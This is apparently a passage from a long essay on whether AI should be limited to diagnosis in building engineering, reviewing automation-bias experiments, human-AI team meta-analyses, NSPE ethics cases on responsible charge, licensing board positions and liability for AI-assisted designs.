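The icing experiment is one of 18 in a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies. The claim that automation does more harm once it moves from analysing information to selecting an action comes from this meta-analysis. That move is also the step from diagnosis to design. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis, which three of them had worked on, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

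Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two versions of an aid that did different amounts of the work. The researchers ranked the versions from least to most automated, then ranked how well people did with each. If a difference in performance was not statistically significant, they counted it as a tie. To measure how closely the two rankings agreed, they used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order):

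τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance)

A pair means two versions of the aid in the same experiment. The table shows the average correlations between automation and performance.

| Performance | All experiments with data | Experiments that crossed from analysis to action selection |
|---|---|---|
| Routine work | +0.51 | +0.68 |
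| After the aid broke down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the aid worked, but with worse performance when it stopped and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where such a breakdown would be serious.

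Only two experiments underlie the −0.90 correlation, which would otherwise strongly support stopping AI at diagnosis. Six of the 18 experiments crossed from analysis to action selection, and four of those six have no data on performance after a breakdown. The four include the icing experiment and a 1990 experiment in which Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations. Crocoll and Coury's participants were students, and their experiment had a correlation of +0.71 for routine work. The other two experiments, which do have data on breakdowns, had correlations of −0.82 and −1. These correlations are based on ranks, which don't show the size of an effect, so even a correlation of −1 can come from a modest loss.

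### When the diagnosis itself is wrong

The −0.82 comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The faults, such as a leaking or blocked valve or a defective sensor, were similar to those in the office building. The students had to identify each fault, order the right repair from a menu and keep the oxygen level within limits until the repair was finished.

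One group of 14 worked without help. The other three groups each had a different aid, which diagnosed every fault correctly until it gave one wrong diagnosis late in the experiment. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

| What the aid did | Students who got that fault wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 14 |
| Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
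| Named the fault and listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out once the student agreed | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids are not significant, and groups of 14 are too small to reveal any but a large difference. The difference between students with an aid and those without one is much clearer. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while nearly everyone without one identified the fault correctly. Withholding the recommendation did not visibly protect students, because the mistake was in the diagnosis, which every aid displayed.

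This is automation bias, and it can happen even when people check. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the error. Manzey and colleagues concluded from a second experiment that people can follow wrong advice from an aid for three reasons: they do not collect all the evidence, they see evidence against the advice and dismiss it, or they look at the evidence without taking it in. A record that an engineer opened every drawing before approving a design would rule out only the first reason.

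Manzey and colleagues describe earlier studies with the same kind of simulator, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail were less likely to check it properly. A firm could therefore include some wrong diagnoses in its training, so that engineers see the aid fail before they use it on real faults.

In the same experiment, recommending actions added little when the diagnosis was right. Students who received only a diagnosis took 28.3 seconds on average to order the correct repair, and those who also received a list of actions took 28.5 seconds. The oxygen level was out of range for about as long in both groups. Only the aid that carried out the actions did clearly better on both measures. The recommending aid's benefit therefore came mostly from its diagnosis. But the students had already learned the standard response to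 each fault, so the list gave them little new information. An engineer who has never replaced a chiller might gain much more from a proposal.

At the end, the researchers switched all the aids off. The students who had received a diagnosis, with or without recommended actions, controlled the oxygen level better than they had at the start. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. This explains the −0.82. Three aids make three pairs. The two less automated aids tied, and the most automated aid did worse than both, so:

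τ = (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2) = −0.82

So the loss appeared when the aid carried out actions, not when it recommended them. That leaves only one of the 18 experiments that could show a loss after a breakdown at the step from diagnosis to recommendation. The same three researchers ran that experiment too, so the two results behind the −0.90 do not come from independent teams.

For an engineer reviewing a proposal, accepting a bad design is also a greater danger than a breakdown, which corresponds to losing access to the AI and having to design without it. Accepting a bad chiller design is closer to following wrong advice, as the pilots did. The meta-analysis counted such errors as signs of poor situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing. Situation awareness had a weaker correlation with automation, at −0.29. It fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

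The direct evidence on wrong advice is mixed. Manzey and colleagues report that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a pattern like the icing result in military command decisions in 2007. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended one specific option. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others, by contrast, people spent more time checking an aid that would act unless they vetoed it than one that only made recommendations. They also coped better when it failed, although differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret. Some evidence therefore suggests that a wrong recommendation does more harm than a wrong finding, but it comes from a few small experiments.

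### Trained operators in realistic simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about skilled work. Only four of its 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of automation on that measure or on any of the other five in the meta-analysis.

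Jamieson and Skraaning then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, while a computer system supported them to different degrees. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose, and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the support system never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, and the support system kept helping the crews as intended. A working support system should make a broken valve easier to handle. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the support system itself to stop working or suggest a wrong step.

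Their other criticisms concern the measurements and the sample size. The situation awareness test measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had eight crews, which may be too few to detect a difference. When the researchers asked the operators directly, their answers suggested they felt less involved as automation increased.

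Wickens and colleagues are right about the valve, so the nuclear experiment does not show that trained crews would notice a wrong recommendation. However, they accept that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open. The experiment with pilots remains the best evidence that wrong commands mislead professionals too, but it had only nine pilots per group, and each pilot faced an unfamiliar type of icing on some approaches.

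Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that fixed levels of automation work as rules. They cite a US aviation report on airlines that based their policies on a simple scale of automation levels. After some experience, several airlines dropped the scale because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit it. A firm that tells its engineers to use AI "for analysis only" may have the same difficulty, because some tools rank possible causes and attach a usual repair to each one, as the Trane troubleshooting guide does.

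### From operating a plant to designing one

The participants in these experiments watched a running system, had seconds or minutes to respond, and mostly chose from a few known actions. None of them designed anything, so applying the results to an engineer who is designing a cooling system is an inference that could overstate or understate the effects.

An engineer has more time than a pilot and can ask colleagues or run a solver, which should make wrong advice easier to catch. But a pilot with a wrong display could feel the aircraft shake, while an engineer may get no such warning until the chiller is installed. A design also contains many more decisions to check.

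The life-support experiment offers some indirect evidence about that last difference. For the faults that were easiest to verify, students checked 97.6% of what they needed to. For the hardest, which required two readings and two tests, they checked 91.1%. The drop was largest among students whose aid carried out the repair. Most of them looked at the readings but tended to skip the tests that would have separated two possible causes. If people skip checks when a full check takes four steps, they may skip more when they review drawings with hundreds of choices, though no one in the experiment had a comparable review to do.

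### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

Evidence about current AI comes from a much larger collection of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. The tasks range far beyond engineering, so the agents convert each result to a common scale called g:

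g = (average score of people with AI − average score in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary, and the agents also apply a small correction for experiments with few participants.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. In 2024, an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar pattern (g = 0.64 and −0.23).

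An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose an engineer working alone is right 70% of the time, and an AI is right 90% of the time. The engineer reviews the AI's answers, corrects 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the right ones. The result is:

share right = 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.84

The engineer does much better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone would have done better still. Review improves the outcome only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. When the AI is right 90% of the time, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 99%, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. This problem did not arise in the earlier chiller calculation, which assumed that a reviewer catches four in five bad designs and never spoils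 a good one.

If AI becomes better than engineers at some kinds of design, requiring an engineer to make every choice could produce worse designs on average, which is a serious challenge to human control. In the experiments that tested AI alone, people gained most from AI when it was better than they were, and they could have achieved much of that gain simply by following it. Training engineers to distrust AI can reduce the harm from its mistakes, but it can also lead them to reject correct advice, so a firm can lose more than it gains.

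Other results suggest that dividing the work may help. People gained more from AI when the two handled different parts of a task, and the combination also compared better with the stronger of the two working alone. These results are consistent with having AI diagnose the fault and an engineer design the repair, but they are equally consistent with the reverse, so they don't show who should do which part, which still matters.

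Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone clearly beat people at making decisions, but the two performed about equally at creating things. If diagnosis counts as a decision and design as creation, AI's advantage would be in diagnosis. The match is loose, however, because design also involves decisions, such as choosing a chiller from a catalogue. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all their comparisons between kinds of task and ways of working as exploratory. The experiments that divided the work between people and AI may also have differed from the rest in other respects, such as the AI they used or the people they recruited.

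The researchers estimate that more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, not chance, so the average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular engineering office. The benchmark is also demanding, because in each experiment it is whichever of the two scored better. Nobody may have known in advance which that would be, and it was sometimes ahead partly by luck. The researchers add that their figures do not show how working with AI affects people's skills over time.

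Experiments that calculate g have another limit, which matters particularly for design. Their scores can only reflect requirements the researchers knew about. If the scoring left out the server room, an engineer who discovered it by visiting the office building on a Saturday would get no credit. AI may therefore look stronger in these experiments than it would be on a real project. The difference depends on how often unwritten requirements decide whether a design works.

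### Choosing between AI-generated designs

When an AI produces many designs, the engineer's job changes from designing to choosing. *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) studied how the presentation of the designs affects that choice. The 156 participants were students at a US university, 29 of them drone hobbyists and 127 from an engineering design course. Each participant had to choose the best of 2, 8 and 16 AI-generated drones for three jobs, such as carrying equipment to monitor wildfires.

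For each job, participants saw the same drones in three forms: as 3D pictures, as performance data in tables and charts, and as both together. Most people changed their choice when they switched from pictures to data. They found the best drone most often with the data alone. Adding pictures to the data generally made their choices worse. Among the hobbyists, it lowered accuracy by 0.71 standard deviations with 2 drones and by 0.52 with 8. With 16 drones, the drop was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

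Seeing pictures seems to have made people favour familiar shapes. When they saw only pictures, participants strongly preferred symmetrical drones with all their propellers at one level. When they saw pictures alongside the figures, fewer people chose the unusual designs. Generative design is useful partly because it can find good solutions that people would not think of, and that benefit is lost if engineers reject those solutions on sight.

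It is less clear that these rejections were mistakes. Xu and colleagues defined the best drone by hover time, maximum lift, payload and cost, all weighted equally. But the wildfire job also required the drone to fly steadily in a crosswind, and the researchers had told participants to use their own experience and consider real conditions. Someone who rejected a lopsided drone because it looked unstable in wind may have been applying a requirement that the scoring left out. Although a picture can bias an engineer, it can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the figures. Showing the figures first and the pictures afterwards might reduce the bias and still let engineers spot some of these problems, though the experiment did not test this.

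Accuracy also varied with the number of drones on offer across the three jobs. Xu and colleagues conclude that more options overwhelmed people, but the jobs also had different requirements, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a long list of AI proposals does not ensure that an engineer will consider each one properly.

The participants only had to choose among AI designs, which is a different task from coming up with ideas. AI examples could also narrow the ideas that engineers come up with themselves. Researchers call this design fixation, and Xu and colleagues trace concern about it to work by Jansson and Smith in 1991. In the office building, an engineer who first sees a finished chiller design may spend the week comparing chillers and never think of changing the control sequence. Seeing the leaking valve first would not give the engineer a particular solution to start from.

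AI can also help engineers consider more options. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and other design researchers, in which ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney helped designers define a problem and generate ideas, but not select and evaluate them. If that holds for engineering, AI may be more useful for suggesting remedies that an engineer has overlooked than for recommending one. A list of five different remedies would also be less likely than one finished drawing to make an engineer fixate on a single solution, although neither experiment compared the two.

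### Giving the finding before the proposal

An engineer can start assessing a problem before seeing a proposal. Zhang (2024) distinguishes two ways to support pilots in *Beyond Recommendations*. One presents a recommendation in an emergency, which pushes pilots to reason backwards from the recommended decision to the evidence. The other helps them assess their surroundings throughout the flight and recommends nothing, so they reason forwards from the evidence to a decision. Zhang suggests that the second kind of system could add a recommendation in an emergency. The pilots would already be following the situation by then and could judge the recommendation against their own assessment.

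In the office building, the AI could show the engineer the temperatures around the leaking valve and explain what they mean. Before opening the AI's proposal, the engineer would list the remedies worth considering and what else they need to know, such as who uses the building at weekends. If the proposal recommended a new chiller, they could compare it with their own list, and they could add any remedy they had missed. This takes perhaps an hour, which is a short time when deciding whether to replace a chiller but too long when changing a setting that an operator can reverse in minutes.

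Explanations may help here too, since people in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected gained more from AI when it explained itself. But those experiments compared AI with and without an explanation, so they do not show that an explanation alone works better than a recommendation. An explanation can also be wrong. Starting with the diagnosis would not have helped the 18 students who accepted a false one, 11 of whom had the contradictory readings in front of them. Before writing down any remedies, the engineer could predict what will happen to the coil temperature when the pumps stop, and then stop them, because a wrong prediction is harder to overlook than a reading that does not fit.

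## Why a human engineer is held responsible for the design

People who check a machine's work can accept a wrong answer, as some students did in the life-support experiment. US professional rules nevertheless make the engineer who signs a design responsible for it, no matter how much of it a machine produced. Engineers defend these rules with several arguments, but only some of those arguments are reasons to stop AI from proposing designs.

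### A thorough check and a cursory one

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership organization, has a Board of Ethical Review that applies the society's code of ethics to particular situations. The board addressed AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*.

The case describes "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer with two jobs for one client. One was a report on an organic compound that was causing concern as a contaminant, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A had observed for over a year. The other was a set of plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident in writing, and had relied on a mentor, who had recently retired, to review drafts. Engineer A turned to newly released AI software, which they had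 never used before.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information into the AI and refined the draft with a few prompts, then checked key facts against journal articles and searched for the phrasing online to check that it was not copied. For the plans, the AI produced layouts and technical specifications, which Engineer A gave a cursory review and adjusted in places to suit the site. Engineer A did not tell the client about the AI in either case.

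The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required, so the client told Engineer A to revise them.

The board reached separate conclusions on the report, the plans and disclosure:

- **Report:** The use of AI was partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had verified the text. But Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission, which the board compared to publishing it, and had not documented the technical sources. Both were unethical.
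- **Plans:** Using an AI drafting tool was not unethical in itself. It was unethical to seal the plans (certify them with a licensed engineer's official stamp) without having kept responsible charge of the tool and its output.
- **Disclosure:** Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. Engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant part in the result.

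The opinion is not quite consistent on disclosure. In its discussion, the board says the AI shaped both documents so much that the code's rule on giving credit warranted disclosure. Contracts may settle the matter in practice. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report from the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade body for US engineering firms, says some infrastructure owners now include contract terms on disclosing and approving AI use.

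In Case 24-2, Engineer A checked the report far more carefully than the plans, so the case cannot show whether the plans were worse because AI is worse at design than at writing reports or because they got less checking. A thorough review might well have found the missing safety features, because local regulations required them. The board judged an engineer's conduct, not the abilities of AI, and it left legal questions aside.

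### What responsible charge requires

NSPE's definition of responsible charge requires an engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents that someone else prepared is not enough if the engineer took no part in developing them. NSPE's *BER Case 20-02* dates the current form of the definition to September 2019.

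This last clause is much older than today's AI. The definition of responsible charge in Wisconsin Administrative Code's *A-E 4* (1975) already excluded casual review of prepared plans and delegation of any decision that needs professional judgement.

NSPE's definition is not law, but state rules are. Under the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), an engineer who delegates work and wants to seal it must have full professional knowledge and control of it. The engineer must also:

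- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and direct it throughout its development
- know its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements personally
- be able to answer detailed questions about the engineering decisions
- accept full responsibility, and keep the records that prove responsible charge.

Suppose the owner of the office building asks an AI to design a chiller replacement and sends the finished drawings to an engineer to seal. The engineer may review every line and find no mistakes, but did not direct the work as it developed. Correcting the drawings might not solve this. *Sealing of AV Drawings* (2020), an opinion from the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors about a consultant's drawings, allows an engineer to revise another licensed engineer's design. It does not allow an engineer to seal a design if no licensed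 engineer did or directly supervised the original. An AI has no licence, so the same reasoning would bar the engineer from sealing the owner's drawings.

Identical drawings can be accepted from one engineer and rejected from another because of what each knows about how the design was made. An engineer who was involved from the start can explain which options the AI discarded, what cooling load it assumed, and whether anybody asked about weekend use, but someone who receives only the finished drawings cannot see any of this.

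An engineer could visit the building, work out the peak load and list the constraints before asking the AI for a draft, then question the choice of pump, have the AI revise it and recalculate the result. The board in Case 24-2 compared this way of working to directing an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, understand the output, and accept it only when satisfied that it meets professional standards. The board therefore did not call AI drafting unethical in itself, but objected that Engineer A had skipped these steps.

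By this standard, some ways of generating a design are easier to supervise than others. If the language model writes an engineering model, the engineer can correct each constraint before a solver chooses any parts. The engineer has no such chance when the language model produces a complete design from a single request. An agent that runs 40 rounds of simulation overnight falls in between, because the engineer may have set the objective and the limits but did not direct the rounds. Neither NSPE's definition nor North Carolina's rule specifies how much direction is enough.

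North Carolina's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) go further than most boards' rules, requiring an engineer to control the data that goes into an AI system and to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. This works well for a calculation or a diagnosis, where a second method should give the same answer, but less well for a design, which has many acceptable answers. An engineer could confirm with conventional software that GPT-6 Astra's stent has less strain in its bends, but would be unlikely to arrive at the same 1,650 values independently. A strict reading would exclude the designs that engineers could not have found themselves, which are where AI could help most. A more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to reproduce the evidence that the design is sound.

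### Earlier rulings on software

The board has relaxed its standard before. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that others had prepared under his general direction. He helped set the concept and the design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check each design in detail. The board found this unethical, interpreting the code so literally that an engineer would have had to carry out every task behind a drawing to seal it.

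Many engineers objected that this conflicted with normal practice. The board responded in NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6), on computer-aided drafting and design. It decided that engineers may seal plans that they or people under their direction prepare on a computer, provided they check and review the plans "in some detail". The board also said it would now decide Case 86-2 the same way. But it warned that software could become a "crutch", and that engineers might be tempted to adopt a solution they did not fully understand because the system had worked well before.

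The chief engineer had directed the work but not checked it. The 2019 definition of responsible charge addresses the opposite failing, checking work without having directed it. An engineer who seals an AI's design would need to both direct the work and check it.

NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design* (Case 98-3) concerned competence. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing buildings or roads bought a CD-ROM after reading an advertisement that promised: "never designed a highway before? No problem." He then began to offer design and construction services. The board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill. It said that technology must never replace engineering judgement. Engineer A, by contrast, had the relevant expertise and could have checked the plans properly.

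The board relaxed the standard because, it said, the code must reflect "generally prevailing practices" and not impose an impossible ideal. If most engineers come to approve AI-generated designs after a quick look, a future board could use the same reasoning to accept that practice. The ethical standard is therefore a weak safeguard against a gradual change in the profession's habits.

### Positions on AI since 2025

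US licensing boards agree that the engineer remains responsible. Their national council, NCEES, adopted a position statement on AI at its 2025 annual meeting (NCEES, *Licensure Exchange*, 2025). Under the statement, engineers must check AI outputs independently before using them, must not use AI to work outside their competence, and should be able to document the methods, data and assumptions behind a result. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees for guidance and noted that it was not part of the state's law or rules. The full text appears in the board's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026).

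Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that when boards investigate complaints, they should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She recommends using AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and summaries, before it "touches design, analysis, or anything signed and sealed". This groups diagnosis with design, since both are engineering work.

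The ACEC Research Institute's report draws on interviews with 21 industry leaders, according to Construction Defect Journal's *ACEC Research Institute Report* (2026). Public owners among them cared little whether a firm used AI as long as the work was right. The report advises firms to have a person review AI-generated engineering work before it influences a decision. This advice comes close to letting AI propose anything that a competent person then checks, but licensing authorities told the institute that engineers must stay involved throughout and that reviewing the final documents is not enough. The institute is reporting opinions, and a sample of 21 leaders does not show how most firms behave.

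NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) summarises a survey of companies that insure engineers and architects. These insurers hold the licensed engineer responsible for verifying AI-assisted work, as they do with work by an intern. Most said their underwriters did not yet use AI as a criterion, but they were starting to ask how firms supervise and review such work.

Since March 9, 2026, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, a professional body based in Britain, has required its members and the firms it regulates to follow its global standard on AI, under which they must keep registers of AI risks. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* describes this standard and reports that the European Construction Industry Federation opposes new layers of liability where authorities enforce existing law, provided human experts can audit and trace the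 use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a round table at a mechanical engineering congress in Brazil, argues that AI should support engineering judgement and not replace it.

These positions regulate what the engineer must do, and they mostly apply the same duties to an analysis as to a drawing. None of them would limit AI to diagnosis.

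### Someone must answer for harm

If a badly designed pipe support breaks and injures a technician, the technician cannot sue a language model. Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, point out that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot take on a designer's responsibility. They also expect software companies to disclaim liability for what their products generate. In North Carolina, the right to practise engineering is personal and not transferable (North Carolina General Assembly, *Chapter 89C*). The technician can therefore hold the engineer who signed the design responsible.

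But a signature makes the design no safer if the signer cannot check the work. In the earlier invented example, 10% of the AI's chiller proposals were wrong and the reviewer missed one in five of those, so the expected loss was $10,000 per proposal. Suppose the engineer has one afternoon to review drawings that need a week, and misses four in five:

0.10 × 0.80 × $500,000 = $40,000

The signature helps determine who pays the $40,000, but it does nothing to reduce it.

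Long before AI, some engineers approved work they had not checked. VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* describes an engineer who testified that his only role was to let someone use his seal on land surveys. He was not a licensed surveyor and had not visited the properties. Another respondent said that a student had made the seal on a computer, with the engineer's name misspelled, and that "everyone does it". The licensing board suspended their licences, but only after people had received the surveys.

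Some seals are forged. In *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), an official of North Carolina's board describes a national rise in fraud through freelance websites, where sellers often use real engineers' licence numbers. The official also says people have used AI to create fraudulent documents. NCEES committees have considered replacing the image of a stamp with digital authentication like that used in banking (*Action Items and Conference Reports*, 2026). This would show who signed a drawing, but an engineer could still sign one without understanding it.

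Holding one engineer responsible can also be unfair. An employer may choose the AI tool, set the deadline and cut the time for review, yet the engineer who sealed the drawings may lose a licence. The rules on responsible charge offer some protection, because an engineer without real control has grounds to refuse to sign, but the engineer may lose their job for refusing. It is fairer for the firm to share the responsibility, and North Carolina's rules of conduct bind engineering businesses as well as individuals.

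The clearest disciplinary cases about AI involve lawyers. In August 2026, the US patent office publicly reprimanded a patent attorney for filing a chart with AI-invented citations, purportedly from the official record of the patent in dispute (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). The attorney had used a second AI tool to review the first one's work, but the errors still reached the court (Kline, 2026, *In re Mitchell*). A federal appeals court suspended another lawyer for six months over a brief with AI-invented material and false statements about his use of AI. In *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals then suspended him from immigration practice for the same period.

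These cases suggest that a licensed professional will not escape discipline by blaming the AI, or by having one AI check another. They are an imperfect guide to engineering, because nobody can look up whether a chiller will be large enough in 2040 the way a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes.

Many engineers never sign anything under a licence. US states commonly exempt engineers who work for manufacturers on the company's own products, so the designers of a robot or a stent may not need one. Most people who run web services don't need one either. NSPE considers such exemptions too broad. It also holds that people who design, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Its members would gain from that, since licensing is their profession's main distinction. Manufacturers still answer to customers, courts and regulators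 when a product fails, so someone can be held to account without a licensed engineer making every design choice. A company could accept liability for a design that an AI produced, and so could an engineer who had directed the AI properly.

### Knowing the site and its users

An engineer who visits the site can discover unwritten needs, such as the server room that runs all weekend. This is a better reason to involve a human in the design itself, because it concerns the design's quality and not just who is liable if it fails. North Carolina's rule reflects this by requiring engineers to know a project's needs and special requirements personally.

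An engineer who knows a site well can still miss written requirements. In Case 24-2, Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and adjusted the plans to suit it, but missed safety features that the regulations specified. A program that compared the plans with the regulations might have caught the omissions. Software may be more reliable for checking a long list of written requirements, though familiarity with a site helps with those that nobody has written down.

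Engineers do not always have this knowledge either. An engineer who works from another city and never speaks to the tenants may know less than an AI system with access to the building's electricity readings, which would show that something runs all weekend. Technology suppliers told the ACEC Research Institute that many AI errors come from missing context, and that a firm's own standards and project histories make the output more reliable. The suppliers have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. As firms connect AI to more of their records, the engineer's advantage will shrink to what people notice on site or tell someone they trust.

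This argument supports having an engineer find out what the users need before the AI designs anything. It gives much less support to requiring the engineer to choose the pump as well.

### Trading off cost, safety and appearance

Even with complete information, someone has to decide how much each goal matters. Suppose the new chiller could go on the roof for $420,000 or in the basement for $470,000. On the roof, people in the street would see it. In the basement, technicians would have to lift heavy parts in a cramped space, which would raise the expected number of serious injuries over the chiller's life from 0.01 to 0.03. If s is the amount the owner would spend to prevent one serious injury, hiding the chiller in the basement is worth it only when:

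value of a clear roofline > $50,000 + 0.02 × s

The clear roofline has to be worth more than $70,000 if s is $1 million, and more than $110,000 if s is $3 million. An AI can do this calculation, but measuring the building won't show what the view or a technician's safety should be worth.

It isn't obvious that an engineer should decide this either. The owner pays, the neighbours see the roof, and the technicians bear the risk. Legislators and code writers have already set minimum levels of safety, and an engineering degree doesn't give anyone special authority on what looks good.

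The engineer has a duty to people outside the contract. NSPE's code of ethics puts public safety, health and welfare first. In North Carolina, if someone overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client, other affected parties and any appropriate regulator. Meeting building codes may not be enough, since insurers in the NSPE survey described them as increasingly "a floor, not a ceiling" for climate risks.

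So the engineer's job is to explain the trade-off to the people it affects and to refuse an option that is too dangerous. AI could help by presenting both locations with the calculation above. Recommending only the basement would be worse, because the owner might never learn that the recommendation assumed a low value for preventing an injury.

### Keeping the skill to judge

Responsible charge assumes that the engineer can judge the design. Kassabian and Lim ask how future engineers will learn to recognise an implausible result if they have never done the work themselves. Americo Scotti, a contributor to the paper by Cunha and colleagues, warns that AI systems build on accumulated knowledge, which somebody will have to keep producing through experiments, teaching and mentoring.

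The insurers reported that staff turnover puts younger engineers into demanding roles sooner, and that errors from insufficient oversight often cause losses large enough to reach a policy's limit. This evidence isn't directly about AI, but it shows what can happen when firms have too few people who can spot a mistake. Engineer A's mentor had left a similar gap in oversight.

Engineers have relied on software and junior staff for decades, and the profession still functions. Most structural engineers no longer analyse large frames by hand, but they can often tell when a computed deflection is ten times too big. Several people the ACEC Research Institute interviewed saw AI as another such tool.

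The comparison is only partly right. Structural analysis software calculates the forces in a frame that an engineer has chosen, whereas an AI may choose the frame. Conventional software also gives the same answer to the same input, while generative AI may not. An intern is a closer match, since interns make choices and mistakes. But an intern learns from being corrected and may one day become the supervisor. An experienced engineer can also often see when an intern is unsure, whereas Kassabian and Lim note that AI's answers lack such signs of doubt. And an intern takes days to produce a set of drawings, which gives the supervisor time to discuss it, while an AI can produce twenty sets in a morning.

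There is little direct evidence on how using AI affects engineers' design skills over several years. The life-support experiment was far too short to show how a career spent approving drawings would affect an engineer.

The concern about skills also applies to AI diagnosis. An engineer who has traced fifty cooling faults by hand knows how a leaking valve behaves and will design the next system with that in mind. If AI finds every fault, younger engineers lose that training even if they still choose every remedy. Instead of reserving all design for people, a firm worried about skills would therefore do better to have its engineers do some diagnosis and some design without AI, then compare their results with the AI's.

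### If AI becomes the better judge

Kassabian and Lim argue, by comparison with self-driving cars, that a technology does not have to be perfect, and that refusing to use it may be unethical once it is demonstrably better than most people. They also observe that people get tired and distracted when they check work, and that AI could do better when there is too much output for anyone to read. If an AI designed safer chillers than an engineer could, letting the engineer overrule it might cause harm, and the results of *AutoAnalysis* make this possibility hard to dismiss.

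An engineer can be responsible for a design while rarely overruling the AI, because the rules on responsible charge require the authority to reject a design but not frequent use of it. In a field where AI is clearly better at design than engineers are, good judgement would mostly mean stating the requirements correctly, knowing which cases the AI hasn't been shown to handle well, and accepting its designs in the rest.

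The difficulty is showing that the AI is better. For software, people can measure this quickly with tests or proofs. For buildings, it may take years to learn whether a design suits its users, and by then a newer model has replaced the one that produced it. The ACEC Research Institute expects the remaining errors in AI output to become harder to notice as the output improves. A rule that relies on human review could then become less effective as the AI becomes more trustworthy. This is a reason for the engineer to put effort into the requirements at the start as well as into checking at the end.

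### Liability for a bad design and for a missed fault

In the United States, an engineer whose design fails is usually liable to the owner only if the owner can show negligence, meaning that the engineer did not use the skill and care that competent engineers ordinarily use, and that this caused the loss. *The design professional's standard of care* (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2025) describes state laws against contract terms that impose a different standard. These laws rest on the principle that designers are liable for negligence but are not required to be perfect.

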